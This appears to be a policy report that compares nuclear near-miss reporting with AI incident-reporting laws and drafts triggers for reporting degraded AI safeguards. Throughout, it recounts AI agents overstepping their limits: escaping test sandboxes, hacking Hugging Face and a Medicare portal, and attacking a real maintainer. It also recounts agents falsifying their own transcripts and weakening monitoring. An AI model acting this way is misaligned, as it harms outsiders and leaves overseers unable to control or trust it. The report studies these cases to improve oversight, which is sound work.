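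However, the corrections come after the event. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out internal fires and floods, and the operators' studies that analysts use instead sometimes date from the mid-1990s. A precursor can reveal an accident path missing from a model only if someone notices the precursor and the plant survives it.

### Undiscovered faults and falling counts

The program had nothing to score while the acid was eating into the vessel head. Inspectors' findings partly make up for operators' missing reports, but at Davis-Besse the inspectors missed the corrosion too. Once a fault is found, analysts can score the time it lasted, but only up to one year. FirstEnergy believed that the nozzle had leaked for six to eight years, and the faulty pumps were as old as the plant.

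This biases the statistics. Any recent year will look safer than it was, because some of its faults have not been found yet. The NRC can correct its index for a fault only after someone finds it.

The same doubt applies to the low precursor counts of the past decade. Plants may have become safer, or operators and inspectors may be finding and reporting less. The NRC notes that inspection findings accounted for 69 percent of precursors in the ten years to 2016 but only 51 percent in the ten years to 2024. Either fewer mistakes by operators or less searching by inspectors would produce such a fall.

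Some precursors are much harder to miss than others, which allows a partial check on reporting. Everyone at a plant knows when the reactor trips or outside power is lost, but a failed pump may go unnoticed for months. If reporting had deteriorated, the count of hidden faults should have dropped while the count of disturbances held steady. The NRC tests the two groups separately and found no significant trend in either between 2015 and 2024. This is only mildly reassuring, because there were just 74 precursors in those ten years. In a simple comparison of the first five years with the last five, the count would have to rise by about 60 percent to reach the usual standard of significance, so a drop in reporting of a quarter could easily go undetected.

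The total risk is even harder to estimate than the count, because two events accounted for about 65 percent of it. If such events occur at random, two in one decade is reasonably consistent with a true average anywhere from one every 40 years to seven per decade. That thirtyfold range doesn't include any error in the scores themselves.

### Comparing events with one another

Scores are more reliable for ranking events than for predicting accidents, because many errors affect the scores of all the events being compared. If the model overestimates the chance of losing outside power, two diesel failures at the same plant will both score too high, but the worse one will still rank first. An agency with limited staff can use the ranking to decide which events to study.

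The ranking is less reliable for comparing events across plants and decades, because the models differ. It is also a poor guide to which event other plants can learn most from, as the two 1977 events at Davis-Besse showed.

Davis-Besse appears unusually often near the top of the list. It had two events at about 10⁻³ or above in 1977, another in 1985, and the corroded head in 2002. The last two are weak evidence by themselves, since if seven events were spread at random over a hundred reactors, at least two would fall at the same reactor about a fifth of the time. But four events at one reactor should have been reason enough to examine the plant more closely, and three of them had already happened when the NRC was rating its operator a good performer.

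## Checking which AI failures must already be reported before harm occurs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Officials in California, where OpenAI is based, said the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

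A nuclear plant must report a badly degraded safeguard even if nothing leaks. As of early December 2026, an AI developer whose safeguard failed without hurting anyone would usually not have to report the failure under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, or the EU AI Act and its code of practice. The main exceptions are a clause in both state laws on models that deceive their developers, and the European Commission's view that a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable.

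### California's injury requirement

SB 53, which took effect in 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Brookings, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

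An analysis by the California State Assembly lists what counts as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions

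All but the last of these require harm. For a catastrophic risk, the harm must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft. Under a comparable nuclear rule, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant would not have had to report the hole in its reactor vessel head until somebody was injured.

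Earlier bills came closer to the nuclear approach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed similar wording in June 2025, but the later amendment removed it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, calls it a mistake that the narrower law did not cover the OpenAI hack. The older wording explicitly covered failed controls, though it would still have required a judgment about risk.

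SB 53 gives Cal OES one other source of information, the quarterly summaries that large developers must send it of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A summary might mention a failed safeguard, but the developer chooses which assessments to carry out. LawAI points out that the developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

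Incident reports can contain very little detail. The developer must say when the incident happened, why it counts as critical and whether the model was in internal use, and must include a "short and plain" account of events. The developer need not say how long the safeguard was down or what else was still working. An NRC analyst could not have scored the South Texas relief valve without those two facts.

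### When a model deceives its developer

The deception clause is the only part of SB 53 under which a developer may have to report a compromised safeguard before anyone is harmed. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It doesn't cover a bug that stops the monitoring software from recording for a month, because no model has deceived anyone. It also doesn't cover a model that deceives only its users or an outside company, and it probably doesn't cover an agent that gets past an access limit but leaves accurate logs of how it did so.

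The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is sensible because researchers routinely provoke deception in tests, and Cal OES would learn little from a report on each one. The NRC's telephone rule has a similar exception for safety systems that start as part of a planned test.

Whether the exception applies depends on what the test was for. A developer does not have to report that a model lied to its monitors in a test designed to see whether it would. The Hugging Face agents, however, were being tested on their hacking ability, and some of them falsified the transcripts of their own actions. A hacking test is not designed to elicit falsified transcripts, so the exception arguably does not cover the falsification.

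The exception has a drawback, because operators also find many hidden faults through tests. The pumps at Davis-Besse in 1977 and the relief valve at South Texas both failed in tests. Suppose a developer tests its monitoring system by having a model try to deceive it, and finds that the system would have missed most of the deception for the past six months. Under the exception, the developer would not have to report this serious weakness, even though it was relying on the system throughout that time.

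The last condition is the hardest to apply. The model must have deceived its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). NRC analysts calculate a similar increase, in the probability of core damage, but they have a risk model of each plant and can subtract a baseline. AI developers have no comparable risk model. The baseline is also unclear, since an AI model caught deceiving its developer may have been just as dangerous the day before.

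Some threshold is necessary. Without one, a developer might have to file a report whenever a coding agent misstated whether it had run a test, and the NRC's experience suggests that a regulator soon comes to see such reports as a burden. But the nuclear rule on lost safety functions depends mostly on whether working equipment remained, while under SB 53 a developer must judge the chance of mass casualties. The developer also has an incentive to decide that this chance has not materially risen, since filing a report would amount to saying that it had.

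In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and some tampered with the record. That is close to what the clause describes, so the incident may have fallen below the threshold because of the condition about catastrophic risk. Training compute is another possible obstacle, because public data do not establish whether the main model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

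### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but developers have no reporting duty under it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's amended deception clause, like California's, has an exception for evaluations and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. The other definitions largely follow California's SB 53, so New York will have the same gaps.

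Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office can also make rules, which may eventually clarify the deception clause. The 24-hour limit for imminent threats is the same as California's.

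New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no express limit of this kind, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. A company would probably offer its public models in New York anyway, so the limit matters mainly for internal models.

### Cybersecurity breaches under EU law

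Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not cover safeguard failures that cause no harm.

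The definition fits poorly because its drafters wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as hiring software, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Even a large cyberattack might not qualify, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the Hugging Face attack damaged none.

The European Commission has tried to fix this by interpretation. Its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. They also mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the model can apparently be the attacker as well as the target. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording and requires a company to send a first report within five days of learning that its model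 was involved in such a breach.

LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the reports are meant to tell the regulator about emerging risks. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could cite the Act's narrower wording. It could also argue that a breach was not "serious", a term that neither document defines.

Another difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, during the incident. Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

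### How the AI rules compare with four nuclear triggers

The cases in this table are hypothetical, and nobody is hurt in any of them. The nuclear deadlines are for a telephone call and a written report.

| Nuclear trigger | Nuclear deadlines | Comparable AI case | California: Cal OES, 15 days | New York from 2027: Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
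| Serious damage to a safety barrier | 8 hours, 60 days | A thief copies a model's weights | No | No | Probably, within 5 days under the Code |
| Unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours, 60 days | A model turns out to have recognized the tests its developer relied on | No | No | No incident report, but the Code calls for an updated safety report |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours, 60 days | Monitoring of AI agents stops for a month | Only if a model caused it by deception and catastrophic risk materially rose | Same as California | Only if a serious cybersecurity breach resulted |
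| One cause that disables independent safeguards | No call of its own, 60 days | A faulty update disables both the monitoring and the shutdown system | No | No | No |

The updated safety report in the second row comes from a separate part of the Code, in which signatories agree to revise their report on a model if something materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. This commitment is quite close to the nuclear rule on unanalyzed conditions, but it depends on the company recognizing that its case has weakened.

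The deception clause is the closest match in principle, because it makes the subversion of a safeguard reportable. The EU rule has come closer in practice, since OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. The biggest gap is in the reporting of ordinary failures. Most of the nuclear precursors described earlier began with something mundane, such as a loose fastener, a clogged strainer or a blown fuse. None of the three AI regimes requires a report of the software equivalent unless something worse follows.

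Deadlines are less of a problem. New York's 72 hours and the Code's five days are longer than the NRC allows for a phone call but much shorter than it allows for an LER. However, a developer has no deadline to meet unless an event triggers the duty to report.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament in November.

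OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

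According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept access to the server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response.

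On these facts, SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Nobody was injured, and although the agent attacked somebody else's server, the known facts don't indicate that it deceived OpenAI. It isn't clear that the Australian location would have mattered, but the size of the model might have. Even if OpenAI had been required to report to Cal OES, Australia might have learned nothing from the report, because the law lets Cal OES share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and certain state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

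The RAISE Act was not in force. If it had been, the same definition would have applied to OpenAI, and it would also have mattered whether anyone had developed or operated the internal model partly in New York.

EU law is harder to apply. The Commission's reading could cover an agent that runs commands on a government server. But OpenAI might argue that the breach was not serious, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed personal data. The model may also never have been on the EU market. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

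If all three deadlines had applied and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU Code and 27 August in California. It contacted Services Australia two weeks after the last of these deadlines. Under a reporting law with the right trigger, Australia could therefore have learned of the failure several weeks sooner, provided that somebody passed the report on.

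The longer delay was the 54 days between the agent's break-in and the date by which OpenAI is known to have documented the breach. The email came 29 days after that date. Every fixed-length deadline depends on the developer knowing about the incident, so none would have shortened the first delay. Nuclear plants have the same problem with hidden faults, but their licenses require them to test safety equipment on a schedule. None of the AI reporting rules discussed here sets a schedule for searching old agent runs.

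### What OpenAI has disclosed voluntarily

Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from OpenAI. It published an account of the Hugging Face breach, and in mid-September it released a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which its models act against the company's intentions. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents at the same time. By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month, ABC News reported two cases in which agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring.

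These disclosures are useful, and OpenAI may well have published more than any current law requires. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But OpenAI decides what to search for, what to publish and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes AI companies in general as having this discretion after such breakouts.

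One incident shows how much room that leaves companies not to report. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded the Ruby programming language's package registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, although it looks like a cyberattack by a model. The company may have had a legal reason, such as the model not being on the EU market, or may have judged the attack not serious enough.

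The published cases also can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's safeguards fail or to compare OpenAI with other developers. A company that searches billions of old runs will find more incidents than one that doesn't. US nuclear plants at least share a common list of events they must report.

### Proposed changes in California and Washington

California may soon widen its definition of a critical safety incident. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked for recommendations on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. He announced the resulting proposals on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include broader incident reporting and a state power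 to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

These are recommendations, so the reporting threshold has not changed. In early December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom planned another order to help agencies implement new AI safety laws quickly, though the legislature had not yet passed them. Such an order could prepare agencies to receive more reports, but the statute defines what counts as a critical safety incident.

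Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override this law and those of California and New York. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would displace state AI laws, and the sponsor's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists all three states' laws among those it would override. In at least one version of that act, the override did not depend on the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, developers could be left with no state or federal rule on incident reports.

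No federal law had displaced the state rules by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, although the new Congress might pass a federal standard.

Leading developers signed voluntary commitments in September, and the White House has also made demands of its own. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. A few days later, it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

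## Drafting reportable conditions for AI systems

AI developers have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's Technical Specifications. Before deciding what triggers a report, the drafter of a reporting rule therefore has to specify the outcome to prevent, the safeguards that prevent it, and the performance each safeguard must reach.

### Choosing the outcome to prevent

Definitions of loss of control, the AI counterpart of core damage, vary widely. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, reviews them and finds no consensus. Many researchers have adopted a definition that requires "no clear path to regaining control". A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Under the bill's definition, a coding agent that edited a file it should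 have left alone would count as a loss of control.

Stix and colleagues describe three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. These degrees are useful for planning, but they mostly measure the resulting damage, whereas core damage in a reactor comes before any harm to the public. A comparable AI endpoint might be that a system keeps acting outside its task and its operators cannot stop it within an hour using the measures they already have. The one-hour limit is arbitrary but easy to check.

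Reportable conditions based only on signs of misbehavior would miss failures of monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, and the lowest applies when nobody has observed any indicators of loss of control. A developer whose monitoring had failed would observe no indicators, so it would stay at that level for as long as the failure lasted.

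### Listing the safeguards and their minimum performance

A developer can take most of the list from its own documents, such as its safety framework (its policy for managing severe risks), the system cards it publishes about its models, and any safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). If one of these documents justifies running a model by citing staff monitoring, monitoring belongs on the list.

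Some safeguards are harder to find because nobody wrote them down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered one in July 2026, when agents in a hacking test targeted real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI was in effect relying on the training as a safeguard, but it had no stated minimum performance.

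The table shows what an AI version of the Technical Specifications might look like. The numbers are invented.

| Safeguard | Function | Minimum performance | Periodic test | Longest outage while agents run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Keep agents away from systems outside their task | No connections outside an approved list | Before each run, then daily | None |
| Live monitoring | Alert a person to actions outside the task | Alert within 10 minutes in 90 percent of planted cases | Weekly | 4 hours |
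| Shutdown | Stop every copy of a model | All copies stopped within 15 minutes | Monthly drill | 1 hour |
| Activity logs | Keep a record that agents cannot alter | 99.9 percent of actions recorded | Daily comparison with a separate count | 24 hours |
| Training to stay within the task | Make the model refuse harmful shortcuts | Attacks on outsiders in at most 1 percent of simulated tasks | Before release and after each update | Does not apply |

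Stix and colleagues would put most of the effort into the first row. They argue that researchers understand too little about models' capabilities and tendencies, so they concentrate on where a system runs, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An inspector can check a list of permissions much more easily than a model's tendencies. But it would be a mistake to leave training out of the reportable conditions if the developer relies on it.

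The tests limit how long a fault can stay hidden. If a fault appears at a random time, the next test that can reveal it is on average about 15 days away with monthly tests and three and a half days away with weekly tests.

The developer also needs enough test cases. A monitor that catches ten planted cases out of ten could still miss a quarter of all such cases. It would have to catch 29 in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it catches at least 90 percent, and 299 in a row to show that it catches at least 99 percent. A minimum catch rate is of little use if no developer can run enough tests to check it.

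Planted cases also have to resemble real failures, because a monitor could pass a test full of openly malicious cases and still miss misbehavior that looks acceptable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable, so a monitor that reviews records afterward would probably not have flagged them.

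Automated monitors also miss many more ordinary failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents. A developer should therefore give staff and outsiders an easy way to report a suspected failure.

### A seriously degraded safeguard

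With the list in place, the first trigger can be short:

> A developer must report any listed safeguard that has performed below its reporting limit or been out of service longer than its permitted outage, even if no AI system acted improperly during that time.

Each safeguard would then have two limits. If it falls below the minimum, the developer repairs it and keeps a record. If it also falls below a lower reporting limit, the developer tells the regulator.

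Suppose a developer must report a live monitor that catches less than 70 percent of planted cases in its weekly test, and must repair one that falls below a higher limit. A monitor that catches 62 of 100 cases must be reported even if no agent did anything wrong that week, while one that catches 86 needs repair but not a report. The gap between the limits spares developers from reporting small lapses, much as nuclear operators need not report every worn steam generator tube. It also gives developers a reason to propose a very low reporting limit, so someone else should have to approve it.

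### Operation outside the analyzed conditions

The next trigger covers cases in which every safeguard works as specified but the developer was wrong about the situation:

> A developer must report that an AI system has run in conditions its safety analysis did not cover, or that an assumption in that analysis was false, if either significantly weakened the developer's ability to limit, detect or stop the system's actions.

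Four incidents at Anthropic would be reportable under this wording. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), they happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. A version of Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it got into real companies' systems. The connection would have been reportable as soon as somebody found it, even if no model had used it.

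An agent that ran for two hours longer than the analysis assumed would not be reportable if its access and monitoring stayed the same. People could still disagree about what "significantly" means, as they can under the nuclear rule, and a regulator would probably have to narrow it with published examples, as the NRC did.

### A lost safety function

The third trigger refers to functions, so that a developer with several safeguards does not have to report every breakdown:

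> A developer must report any condition that prevented, or could have prevented, its safeguards from limiting what an AI system can reach, detecting actions outside its task, stopping it, or preserving a record of what it did. The developer need not report the failure of one safeguard under this rule if another listed safeguard was working, did not depend on the first, and could have done the same job in time.

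If a monthly drill shows that the shutdown command does not reach one data center, and staff cannot otherwise stop the agents there within 15 minutes, the developer must report the failure even if the agents have not misbehaved. The developer does not have to report a three-hour crash of the live monitor if a second monitor on separate machines checks the same actions just as quickly during that time.

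"In time" rules out a substitute that reviews the logs overnight, since an agent can do a great deal before the review. The model's training should not count as a substitute either, because a developer could then excuse nearly any failure by saying that the model would probably have behaved well.

### One cause that affects several safeguards or many copies

> A developer must report any single cause that disabled, or could have disabled, two or more listed safeguards, or the same safeguard in two or more separate deployments.

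An expired security certificate that stops both the activity logs and the shutdown command would qualify as a reportable condition. An update that makes a model ignore instructions to stop would also qualify, even if only one customer has noticed, because every copy with that update has the same flaw. A customer's mistake in setting up its own access limits would not qualify if it affects nobody else.

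This trigger matters more for AI than for reactors because copies of an AI model start out identical, whereas pumps of the same model wear differently. But identical copies also make it easy to require too many reports, since nearly every flaw in an AI model exists in all its copies. A rule covering all shared flaws would be as hard to apply as the component rule that the NRC considered and left out. The wording therefore covers only flaws that could disable a listed safeguard.

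It is also unclear how to count such failures. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same fault in many deployments counts as one incident or many. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) gives a partial answer for the AI Incident Database, a public collection. It groups incidents as "variants" if they have the same causes, cause similar harms and involve the same systems. For safeguards, the grouping would have to work without the harm criterion. Filing one report per cause, stating how many copies it affected and for how long, would avoid thousands of duplicates without hiding the scale of the problem.

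### Exclusions, deadlines and contents

A few exclusions would remove most routine cases. Developers should not have to report planned maintenance that stays within the permitted outage, or the planted cases themselves. They should have to report a safeguard that testers switch off on purpose, unless the written test plan names a substitute that performs the same function.

A reasonable deadline for the first report would be 24 hours if a safety function is still lost or an agent is still acting outside its task, and seven days for anything else. A full written report could follow within 30 days. Nuclear plants have 60 days, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

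The definition of discovery matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting. To avoid the open-ended evaluations that the NRC's guidance allows, an AI rule could start the reporting period when an employee first has good reason to suspect a reportable condition, and allow at most ten days to evaluate it. Some reports would turn out to be wrong, but developers could withdraw them, as nuclear operators do.

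A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody looks for incidents, so the drafter can add a search of old agent records to the list of periodic tests. Anthropic has shown that such a search is practical on a very large scale. After discovering that its first search had missed an incident from January 2026, it scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity. Searches should be regular because the January incident went unnoticed until August.

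The written report should give the dates when the failure started, was discovered and ended. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template includes these dates without defining them, so "end" could mean when the system was repaired or when the harm stopped. For a hidden fault, the start date is the most useful and the hardest to establish. Developers should mark it as known, estimated or unknown, and they can estimate it only if they have kept the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used.

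### Trying the wording on the July 2026 test

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and they stopped every run of the test within an hour. The test was a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which AISI had set for seven models over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

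In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. A reporting rule that required injury or damage would not have covered this run.

| Sample condition | Would the July test qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously degraded safeguard | Doubtful | AISI had no monitor built to watch the test live, so none could fall below a limit |
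| Outside the analyzed conditions | Yes | AISI had accepted open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved |
| Lost safety function | Yes | Nothing effectively kept the agents away from outsiders, and their actions went on from 25 to 28 July |
| One cause, many copies | Yes, once investigators had traced the cause to the model | Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine runs and in many later simulations |

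The doubtful result in the first row shows that the sample wording does not cover a safeguard that never existed, since such a safeguard cannot degrade. The rule should also require a developer or tester to name at least one safeguard for each function before a run starts.

AISI could object to the "yes" for a lost function because it had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. This was common practice, and AISI did it to measure what the models could do. To qualify for the exclusion proposed above, however, it would have needed a substitute safeguard. The only safeguards left were the model's training and the caution of strangers, and AISI itself concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

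The common cause took longer to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI edited the summary of Mythos 5's progress from just before it submitted the code, to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays.

In a separate experiment, the investigators ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, and none of the other six models exceeded 8 percent. This is good evidence that the July conduct came from a flaw in the model that other users' copies would share. AISI published the results in October, so a report filed in July would have needed a supplement to include them.

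When the investigators added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays, which they understandably find concerning. But the plain instruction stopped most of the attacks, and AISI had given no such instruction in July. Every test should include a written limit, which is easy to add, along with other safeguards for when it fails.

### When conduct in a test reaches the outside world

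California's clause on deceptive models exempts some conduct according to what the evaluation was designed to elicit. It would be simpler to ask where the effects ended:

> Conduct during a test counts as conduct in ordinary use once it affects a person or system outside the test that has not agreed to take part.

The July attack on the software project would count. The simulated attacks in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) would not, because no action left the simulation. But if OpenAI's list had set a 1 percent limit on such attacks, a 32 percent rate could still be reportable as a seriously degraded safeguard. Real and simulated attacks both provide evidence about safeguards, but somebody outside may also need to know about a real one.

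The July conduct occurred under unusual conditions, which is one argument against counting it. AISI points out that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, so the conduct is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see such behavior. But the configurations made no difference to the maintainer, and developers also run models internally with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

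A reporting duty might also discourage testing, which finds many of the faults. But the duty would apply only to tests that affect outsiders, so testers could avoid it by containing their tests properly. AISI has since stopped treating internet access as the default.

The hardest argument is about what the model believed was real. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and a person who honestly made that mistake would be less to blame. But the investigators found its reasons poor. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, and sometimes took the date, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were fake. Every clearly invalid reason they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have let the model continue.

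Models also make such statements outside tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model has stated that it is in a simulation. A reporting rule should go further and leave out the model's beliefs. The evidence for those beliefs is mainly the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and nobody can fully verify either. It is much easier to establish what reached the outside world.

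### Earlier proposals for near-miss reporting

Recent work on AI governance already discusses near-miss reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes government systems in other fields that collect near misses and unforeseen hazards. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites banking rules that use near-miss data to manage risk and aviation rules that require investigations of near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes coverage of "near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks" among its criteria for rating governance. Still, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

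Most of these proposals would cover the July test, in which something dangerous began and someone stopped it. They are less helpful when a safeguard fails but nothing dangerous follows. The table applies four published approaches to a month in which monitoring was down and no agent misbehaved.

| Approach | What it covers | Would it cover the month without monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI incident | Events that lead to certain kinds of harm | No |
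| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Probably not as an incident |
| Dixon and Frase's proposal for mandatory reporting | Incidents and near misses | Only if a failed safeguard counts as a near miss |
| National security incident regime | Events that weaken a claim in a developer's safety argument | Yes, if the argument relied on monitoring |

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the last approach, which is the closest to the nuclear rules. The paper cites a 2024 report to the NRC from a Connecticut operator whose secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. An AI developer would write a "national security case" made up of specific claims, such as that its system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Any event that clearly weakened a claim would be an incident.

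Requiring a report whenever an event weakens a claim about risk covers more than a list of safeguards can, because it includes unexpected model capabilities. If a novice used the system to design and spread malware, for example, the event would weaken the claim about cyber risk and the claim that the developer had considered all the relevant risks. But this test relies more on judgment, since two engineers may disagree about whether an event weakens a claim, while a monitor that caught 62 cases out of 100 is plainly below a limit of 70. A reporting system could use measured limits for known safeguards and the broader test for conditions the analysis did not cover.

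### Whether AI has a design to fall short of

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, describes researchers as quite optimistic about adapting proven safety frameworks to AI. A skeptic could reply that engineers can say when a reactor part falls short of its approved design because that design stays much the same for decades. AI developers change their models, tools and safeguards from month to month, so on this view there is no stable baseline for calling anything degraded.

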